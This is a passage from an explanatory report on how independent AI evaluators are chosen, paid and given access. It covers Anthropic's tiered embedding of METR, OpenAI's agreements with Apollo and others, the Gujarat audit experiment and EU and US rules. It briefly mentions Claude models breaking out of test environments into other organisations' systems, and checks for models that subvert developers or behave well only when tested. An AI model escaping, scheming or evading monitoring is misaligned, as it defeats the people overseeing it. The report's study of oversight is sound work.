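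|---|---|---|
| For an accurate guess | $16.50 | $14.20 |
| For a high guess, undisclosed | $20.20 | $16.80 |
| For a high guess, disclosed | $24.20 | $18.10 |

The conflict raised the advisers' suggestions by $3.70 when it was secret and by $7.70 when it was disclosed. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to offset the larger increase. Their estimates were higher than those of guessers with unconflicted advisers by $3.90 when the conflict was disclosed and by $2.60 when it was secret. Guessers made less money and advisers made more when the conflict was disclosed than when it was secret.

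Cain and his colleagues proposed two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel that exaggeration is fairer once the listener has been warned.

An evaluator could react either way. It might give a lab the benefit of the doubt on a close call and feel comfortable doing so because its report discloses the free tokens. But the students in the experiment were strangers with no reputation to protect, and the guessers had little chance to check the advice or punish bad advisers. METR, by contrast, publishes under its own name, expects to be judged on its record and has critics who read its reports closely.

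#### Later experiments

Later studies suggest that the harm from disclosure depends on the situation. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving advice could also penalise the adviser. For an AI evaluator, the nearest equivalent is a donor or government that can stop using its work after a misleading report. Complaints from readers who have no other recourse are a much weaker penalty.

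In 2014 Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict of interest. More advisers avoided the conflict when they expected to have to disclose it, so they had nothing to declare and gave better advice. Sah found in 2019 that disclosure made advice less biased when the setting reminded advisers of the professional norm of putting clients first, and more biased when it did not. AI evaluation is a young profession, and its norms are still weaker than those of medicine.

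Disclosure can also make readers too suspicious. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in their methods and sources of funding. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after a government-funded one, and they discounted industry-funded trials even when the methods were rigorous. If readers treated AI evaluations similarly, a careful evaluator that disclosed its free tokens could lose more trust than a careless one that did not disclose its own. Common disclosure rules would reduce this disadvantage because readers could compare evaluators on the same terms.

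These experiments support disclosing free tokens more strongly than they support relying on disclosure alone. An evaluator that must publish the value of its free general-purpose tokens may decide to pay for them, which removes that conflict. It can't buy early access in the same way. If it discloses early access, readers learn about its position, but they still don't know how much to discount the findings, and any criticism the evaluator left out is still missing.

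## Evaluators working inside the labs

Disclosure shows readers how much an evaluator depends on a lab, but it gives the evaluator no new information to report. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI invited evaluators to work inside their companies. Embedded evaluators have nearly the same access as employees, so they can learn far more than they could by testing a finished model. But they also rely on the lab for their desks, their computers and every record they read, and they work beside the people they have to judge.

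### What an evaluator gains and risks

An outside evaluator can observe how a model behaves during a test, while one working inside the lab can also follow the model's training, talk to staff and see how the company uses its own models. This access could help researchers tell whether a troubling incident was an isolated failure or part of a wider problem, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident could not examine that question because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it.

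Better access also makes the evaluator more dependent on the lab, because only the lab can provide it. Fairlight, the invented charity from earlier sections, valued early access to a lab's models at $10 million a year. Suppose it values a place inside the lab at $20 million. If a critical report raises the chance of losing that place by ten percentage points, the expected cost of publishing it is $2 million a year, twice what it would be with early access alone. A contract that stops the lab from vetoing the report doesn't remove this cost if the lab can still end the placement.

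Daily contact with staff can also both help evaluators and weaken their independence. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with embedded evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. This is very useful to an outsider who doesn't know which documents exist. But after months of working with someone, an evaluator may find it harder to write that the person's safety work is careless. METR had already acknowledged strong social ties between its staff and lab employees before any of its staff began working inside a lab under the new terms.

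### The negotiations of autumn 2026

On September 12, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, and he said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Within days, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", though it also wanted labs to be able to protect sensitive information.

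Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 both companies still wanted, in private, strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators' staff could take information to rivals.

The two sides also discussed measures to prevent leaks. One was to have lab employees observe the embedded teams. This might stop an evaluator from copying a secret file, but it would also discourage staff from speaking frankly about their employer. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but reduce evaluators' independence, because an evaluator with several labs to work with relies less on any one of them. How much independence they would lose depends on whether the rule applies to individual researchers or to the whole organisation.

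By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one of the people. The company told Reuters that the report that it was seeking significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish, and that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while they established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

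These replies don't really contradict the unnamed sources. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted a right of approval over some evaluators, and its position on the others may have changed between October 5 and its reply. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a company with a broad right to redact can remove an unwelcome finding just as effectively. Since neither company has published its earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell how much either one changed its position, or whether the prospect of press coverage influenced any change.

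#### What evaluators asked for

Evaluators had set out their minimum conditions in September, in a public letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They called for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide, they also argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the lab it assesses.

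On October 14 METR published a proposal on how developers could better inform the public about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, Reuters reported. The request for private interviews addresses a weakness in METR's earlier work. When METR checked Anthropic's answers for its 2025 sabotage review, it managed to interview only one employee who had not seen those answers. Timely publication matters because a finding about a model is much less useful once the lab has replaced it.

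### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. It will sort evaluators into three tiers and give broader access and publication rights to those it trusts more. The table combines accounts from Reuters and Clubic.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Named members |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What Anthropic chooses to provide for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks |
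| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly | None |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about incidents, the company's practices or the level of risk. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

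This is an improvement for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's reviews of its risk reports, including those published in 2026. The value of the new right to object depends on the categories. A lab suffers some harm if a respected evaluator announces that the lab has hidden something important. However, readers would still not learn what the evidence was, and METR might save its objections for the worst cases to keep the relationship friendly.

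#### What METR cannot see

The METR team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. There are good reasons for each exclusion, but they limit what METR can investigate. Without customer data, METR may have trouble judging how often people misuse Claude. Legal privilege protects confidential communication with lawyers, which may include some of the most candid discussion after a serious incident. There is no sign that Anthropic uses its lawyers to keep information from evaluators.

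The embedded team's lack of access to architectural information matters for safety. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR used such information to conclude that the labs' models could not reason at length without writing anything down. The embedded team might need the same kind of information to notice if a future Anthropic model could do this. Anthropic withholds it because evaluators may also work for other companies, and a leak would be damaging. The company says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. METR would therefore need Anthropic's permission to check one of the assumptions behind Anthropic's safety claims.

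#### Separation from METR's other work

The embedded team works apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This separation extends a practice METR already follows for unreleased models and reduces the risk that a secret learned at Anthropic will reach people who deal with OpenAI.

Restricting what the embedded team shares with the rest of METR doesn't remove the conflict of interest, however. METR as a whole uses free tokens from Anthropic and wants data and early access for its other studies. If the embedded team publishes something damaging, Anthropic could respond by giving less support to a different team. The separation also means that fewer colleagues can check the embedded team's reasoning before publication, and in most organisations sceptical colleagues are one of the better protections against a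 team growing too fond of its hosts.

#### Evaluators on probation

Anthropic starts newer partners with less access and weaker publication rights because it first wants to verify that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. This is a sensible precaution with an unfamiliar evaluator, but it gives the evaluator a reason to make a good impression.

SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, which disclosed the company's lapse with its bioweapon filters. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights once the review is finished. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of an earlier report, and nothing suggests that it will go easy on this one. But Anthropic's promise to reconsider SecureBio's status after the review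 gives the evaluator an obvious incentive to be mild. Anthropic could weaken that incentive by listing in advance what SecureBio must do to gain the extra access and rights, such as passing a security check, and by leaving SecureBio's findings out of the decision.

Anthropic requires evaluators to be financially independent of it, but it is paying Accenture directly for the first phase of work by Accenture and its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. With that much at stake, Accenture hardly meets the letter's condition about other commercial business. Anthropic says that the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such evaluations, and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

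#### Who can end the arrangement

Neither Reuters nor Clubic mentions who can end METR's placement, how much notice they must give, or whether they need a reason. These terms matter about as much as the veto. Suppose Fairlight has a one-year placement at Northgate, the invented lab, and values it at $20 million. If Fairlight publishes a critical report after three months and Northgate can end the placement at 30 days' notice, Fairlight could lose the last eight months, worth about $13.3 million. A ten-percentage-point increase in the risk of that loss has an expected cost of $1.33 million.

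If Northgate had instead promised to keep Fairlight for the full year unless it broke security rules, the report would not put that year's access at risk. Fairlight might still worry about renewal, but it could publish its most critical findings early and have time to follow them up. Northgate would also need to be able to remove an evaluator who leaked secrets. An outside arbitrator could decide such cases, so that Northgate could not use a minor security lapse as an excuse to end its access.

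Anthropic adopted the policy voluntarily, so it could presumably reverse it unless a binding term prevents that. Publicity gives METR some protection, because Anthropic has invited all leading labs to follow its example and would look bad if it expelled its best-known evaluator after a harsh report. But Anthropic could cooperate less without expelling anyone, for instance by classifying more documents as sensitive. METR could report this too, though it would have to show that the change was deliberate.

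### METR's study of the pace of research

METR's most detailed result from its recent work inside a lab is its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that this work began well before the arrangement for embedded evaluators and is separate from it (ETV Bharat reproduces his statement). The assessment still shows what an evaluator can learn with deep access, and how little of the evidence may reach readers.

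METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change came from the use of AI in research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. If AI speeds up its own development enough, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

#### What METR saw

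Anthropic supplied most of what METR asked for. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the evidence ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR received benchmark scores for internal models, records of the computing power used in training, and past data on how efficient the company's methods had become. It also received staff surveys, counts of code written, and figures for spending on AI agents. METR's researchers held about 15 interviews with key staff, covering a wide but predefined range of subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it judged too sensitive to share.

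Two Anthropic researchers met the METR team frequently, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believed the two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have understood the records without such help. But these employees of the company under study also influenced how METR interpreted the evidence.

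#### What METR concluded

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

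METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change. Its best guess was that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was very uncertain about the 80% figure too.

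METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had already published in the system card for a model called Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models that the company had not released. Three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had barely changed. Mowshowitz always doubted that argument, but he considers it valid on the public evidence and thinks the internal models refute it.

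METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data. It wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR needed inside access to reach this conclusion, and Anthropic let it stand, though few companies would welcome such criticism shortly before selling shares to the public.

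#### The limits METR stated

The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on vaguer and more important work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration if AI is about to take over more research tasks.

In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. An evaluator that wanted alarming headlines could have led with that figure, but METR considered it very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

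METR was least sure about future progress. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view. Extra transcripts also overturned one of the Hugging Face investigators' early assumptions. In both cases, a shorter visit would probably have made the report less reliable.

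#### What readers could check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could describe its level of access, say that there were redactions and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

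Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Readers may be persuaded by the fact that sceptical researchers changed their view after seeing the internal data. But METR also said that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret the data, so another competent team might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

Under the third-tier terms, Anthropic could no longer redact whatever it liked. It is unclear how much more METR could have published, because Anthropic still treats details of training and computing power as commercial secrets, and much of this study was about those subjects. McCandlish's argument that the details could help other developers go faster could also apply under the new categories. A better test will come when the six embedded evaluators publish a critical report. METR's list of updates up to November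 5 does not describe any item as their work. According to Tom's Guide, METR is also investigating the cases in which Claude models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

### What OpenAI has done since its pledge

OpenAI signed its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on November 16, about two months after Altman's promise. The four organisations will focus on whether models pursue unintended aims, and on the safeguards OpenAI uses while it trains models and runs them internally.

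Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes. The claims are that training gave models no incentive to subvert the company's intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Apollo plans two reports, which will also list the questions it could not assess.

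These are good questions, partly because OpenAI could be proved wrong. A single well-documented case of a model working against its developers would refute the third claim. If Apollo finds no such case, the value of that result will depend on how many records Apollo could search and whether OpenAI chose them. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised access to selected models and training checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training), relevant training data, monitoring systems and behaviour those systems have flagged, as well as conversations with researchers.

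Goodfire specialises in the internal workings of AI models. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to analyse OpenAI's models from the inside, mainly to monitor training runs and find faults in them. This could give OpenAI some protection against a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. But debugging training runs is a service to OpenAI as well as a check on it, which makes Goodfire's role less clear. If OpenAI later paid to use the software, Goodfire would be assessing a customer's work.

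Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each assessor "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the evaluation. When something seems odd, an employee can investigate a related subject, while an assessor with access to selected models and data may have to ask first. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating, though he hoped the pilot would lead to broader access.

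OpenAI's plan has some advantages over Anthropic's. Four groups with different skills are less likely to share a blind spot than one group of six people. The resources OpenAI lists include source code, which can reveal a lot about a model's architecture, and Anthropic withholds information about architecture by default. A specific list of claims also lets readers check afterwards whether Apollo answered them. However, METR's publication terms at Anthropic look stronger than those Transluce accepted at OpenAI, since Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

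Apollo's fixed four-month term reduces uncertainty. But OpenAI will presumably decide whether to extend it, and will be considering that at about the time Apollo is writing its conclusions.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators keep staff on the premises who can notice dangerous risk-taking early enough to protect the public. Anthropic acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect.

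The comparison with banks explains why a visit every few months isn't enough. Banks and labs both change quickly, hold information that competitors want, and can harm the public if they fail badly. A bank examiner or lab evaluator who works on site can learn about a problem while there is still time to act.

Bank examiners have powers that METR lacks at Anthropic. A bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't tell them to leave after a bad report. The law entitles them to see its records. If they find an unsafe practice, the regulator can order the bank to stop and fine it if it refuses. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, sees only what their agreement allows, and can't make the company change anything. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, Anthropic could keep using it.

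Unlike bank examiners, who normally report in confidence to the regulator and the bank, METR can publish its views on risk without Anthropic's approval. It relies on publication in place of legal power, which works only if someone with influence reads the report and acts on it. A regulator that has seen the full evidence can act without convincing the public. METR has to convince its readers, and redactions make that harder because readers see only part of the evidence.

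Bank examiners can also grow too close to their hosts, even though they have legal authority. Supervisors deal with this partly by rotating staff between banks. METR could do the same with its six employees, but each newcomer would need time to learn Anthropic's systems, and each rotation would add to the number of outsiders who know the company's secrets. A ban on working at two labs at once would make rotation even harder, since METR has few other places to send experienced people.

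### Can six people cover a lab?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that employee-level access gives evaluators as many documents as an employee gets, including risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results. A team that also designs its own evaluations would spend most of its capacity keeping up with them. Krell expects, based on his experience of security audits, that evaluators will find real faults in the areas they reach and miss others completely.

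How much they miss depends partly on how many traces a fault leaves. Suppose Northgate's staff write 1,000 documents a month that bear on safety, and Fairlight's six evaluators have time to read 300, chosen at random. If k of the documents reveal a particular fault, the chance that Fairlight reads none of them is roughly:

(1 − 0.3)ᵏ

Fairlight has about a 17% chance of missing the fault with five such documents and a 70% chance with only one. It will probably notice a monitoring system that fails every week, but it may miss a single decision to skip a test.

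Evaluators can improve on these odds because they don't have to choose at random. A worried employee can point them to the right file, which is one reason METR wants private interviews. They can also use an AI model to read everything and flag what looks important. At Anthropic that model might well be Claude, in which case the evaluators would rely on the system they were judging for a record of its own actions. The investigators at OpenAI had this problem when GPT-5.6 Sol summarised the records of other GPT-5.6 Sol agents.

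There is still a good case for starting with six people, because each additional person could leak information and neither side yet knows which records are useful or whether the redaction rules will work. A small team can find out before a mistake does serious harm. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told the same magazine that companies rarely volunteer such access and that he hoped the practice would become standard. He and Krell both work in the security industry, which sells independent testing, so they have some interest in more of it.

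METR might also have trouble sending more people. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it had been struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It now has placements at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has to divide its experienced staff between them and keep the two groups from sharing secrets. Krell proposed judging Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable. METR estimates that those models are improving about twice as fast as they were a year earlier, so a team that stays at six will cover less of the company's work each month.

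## Taking the choice of evaluator away from the lab

METR has six people inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them, on terms the company adopted voluntarily. A lab in that position can choose the evaluator, pay it, decide what it may see and end the work. A law or a binding contract could give each of these powers to someone else, but the laws passed so far mostly still let the lab choose and pay its evaluator.

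### Four powers and who else could hold them

A lab that chooses its evaluator can reward leniency without asking for it, because evaluators want the lab to choose them again. The remedy is for a regulator or another third party to keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign one to each lab, so that a reputation for mild reports no longer brings in work. The lab may still need a right to object, for instance if the evaluator also advises a competitor, but it should have to give a reason. If only three evaluators qualify, a lab that may reject one without explanation can always rule out the one it fears most.

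An evaluator that bills the lab directly may hold back criticism to protect its next fee. Labs could instead pay a levy into a common pool that pays every evaluator at a fixed rate, or the state could pay evaluators. Either way, no single lab could reduce an evaluator's income because it disliked the findings. Labs might still lobby together for a small pool, so the law should fix the levy for several years. The pool could also cover tokens, which evaluators can buy like anyone else.

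An evaluator needs a legal right to early access and internal records, because funding alone doesn't provide them. The law would list what the evaluator may demand, such as the final version of a model, a version without safeguards, incident records and private interviews, and would name an authority that can punish a refusal. It would also need deadlines, because a lab that takes six weeks to answer each request can use up a three-month evaluation without refusing anything.

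A fixed term would keep a lab from ending an evaluator's work at will, provided an outsider decides whether the lab may cut the term short. Northgate, the invented lab, could have promised Fairlight such a term. An evaluator may still soften its last report to win a second term. A ban on consecutive terms would prevent this, but it would also remove the people who had just learned how the lab works.

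Taking one power away from a lab can leave much of the pressure on its evaluator in place. An evaluator that a regulator assigns and the state pays may still go easy on a lab whose staff decide how quickly it gets the records it needs. The best evidence on the effects of transferring several of these powers at once comes from Indian factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false readings could lose its licence.

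Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the usual system and changed the rules for the other 233 in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
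- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the usual system paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than the estimated cost of taking all the measurements.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew this could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

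#### Effects on the reports

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at plants under the usual system, whose auditors did not expect it. The auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. The auditors had reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, where a reading looks plausible and attracts no attention, but only 19% were there when the readings were repeated.

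The table gives the results for all pollutants together. The figures for the reformed system follow from the paper's regression estimates.

| | Auditors' readings within the limit | Repeat readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Reformed system | about 67% | about 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore removed about 81% of the false reports of compliance, though not all of them.

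Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system. The improvement therefore came from the new arrangement, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This matters for AI because people often defend an evaluator by pointing to the integrity of its staff.

#### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Water pollution fell by 0.30, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

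The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which often stayed above the limit. They had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

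The estimate also depends partly on very high readings from a few plants under the usual system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the average reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the high readings were genuine, but the evidence that audits became more honest is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

#### Which change did the work?

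Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of each change. Testing each one alone would have required many more plants, and the researchers also expected some of the changes to fail on their own. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, the plant can shop for a lenient one. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, and auditors who are paid more but not checked can still take bribes.

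The accuracy bonuses began a year after the other reforms, which gives some evidence of their separate effect. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but they weren't randomly assigned, so something else that changed at the start of that year could be responsible.

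### Assignment with few evaluators

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations can test an advanced AI model, and each has its own speciality and ties to the labs. A random draw from the whole list might assign biologists to assess a hacking risk. An AI scheme would have to draw separately for each subject and exclude anyone with a serious conflict of interest, which could leave one or two names. The lab would then know who its evaluator would be, but it still could not choose one for being lenient.

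Repeat checks also lose force when evaluators do few evaluations. If a regulator rechecks each piece of work with probability q, the chance that it rechecks at least one of n falsified reports is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An audit team in Gujarat could cover up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified every report and each plant had a 20% chance of a recheck, the chance of at least one recheck would be about 96%. An AI evaluator that did four evaluations a year and falsified them all would face only a 59% chance at the same recheck rate. The regulator would have to recheck more than half of its evaluations to raise that to 96%.

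A pollution reading also has a correct value that a second team can measure. An evaluator's verdict on an AI model often rests on judgement, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol did. Two honest evaluators could disagree by more than a dishonest one would distort its result, so paying evaluators to agree might only teach them to copy one another.

The economist David Rahman, in a proposal that Duflo and colleagues mention, suggests that whoever hired the monitor secretly change something and see whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could ask a lab to train a copy of a model with a known fault, mix it in with the ordinary models and record whether the evaluator reported the fault. An evaluator who missed it could be incompetent rather than lenient, but the regulator would want to know about either.

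### What the rules require

The main rules for AI evaluators include neither assignment nor pooled payment. They deal more with access and with what counts as independence.

#### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives labs a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined at the time. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, signatories must test models that pose systemic risks and also have independent outsiders evaluate them. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find no qualified evaluator.

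After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' chains of thought. They must publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators. They may not retaliate against an evaluator that follows some basic rules, and can normally delay publication of its findings by no more than 30 business days.

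The code treats evaluators as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the lab and the lab doesn't control their conclusions. Free access is compatible with this definition because the lab is obliged to provide it. That duty covers only testing of the lab's own model, so free tokens for an evaluator's everyday programming could still create the financial dependence that the definition excludes. The lab also still decides which applicants get access.

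#### Illinois and California

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI labs. The requirement, part of SB 315, applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From January 2028 these developers must hire an independent third party each year to check their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

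The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The law also requires conflict-of-interest screening and publication of the audit report. Under the independence test described in McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, the auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other except payment for the audit, and that payment can't depend on the results.

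This would rule out an auditor that owns shares in the lab, but it is less clear whether it would rule out one that uses the lab's free tokens for unrelated research. Tokens worth millions of dollars look like a financial interest, but they give the auditor no stake in the company. Illinois could settle this by issuing guidance before 2028, and an evaluator that wants the work could avoid the question by paying for its tokens.

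Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the law with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. The EU act defines independence more fully. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. A similar rule for AI would affect evaluators that also sell monitoring or debugging software to labs.

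California has considered regulating evaluators. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Both bills would have given the state some control over who could be an evaluator but left labs to choose among those who qualified. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (July 2026) noted that neither California nor New York required independent audits.

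Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said in December that lawmakers there were considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). They also wanted to avoid expanding government, which makes a state-run system for assigning auditors harder to propose.

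#### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

The one-page accord that AI executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't specify how the reviews should work, Reuters reported. A lab could therefore keep its promise by hiring almost anyone to do the review.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large developers to undergo a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own published safety framework. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models that the lab uses only internally.

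The lab would lose much of its control over the verifier's report, which would go to the government and the lab at the same time. The public version could leave out only information in listed categories, such as trade secrets and cybersecurity, and would have to describe and justify each omission. If an official thought a redaction was too broad, the department could read the full text and decide. The verifier would also have to describe any material limit on its access.

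The lab would still choose its verifier, and the bill's section on verifiers doesn't restrict the lab's freedom to replace it, so the lab could look for the most lenient organisation on the licensed list. The department could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or approved models that turned out to be inadequately safe. That gives verifiers a reason to be strict, though a verifier that expects disasters to be rare may worry more about losing a customer. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which weakens another reason to be careful.

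| | Who chooses | Who pays | Guaranteed access | Test of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The lab, using published criteria for access after release | Access is free, but the parties settle any fee | Most capable released version, version with fewest safeguards, chains of thought | No financial, operational or management dependence, and no control by the lab over conclusions |
| Illinois SB 315 | The lab | The lab | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | No financial interest beyond a fee that doesn't depend on results |
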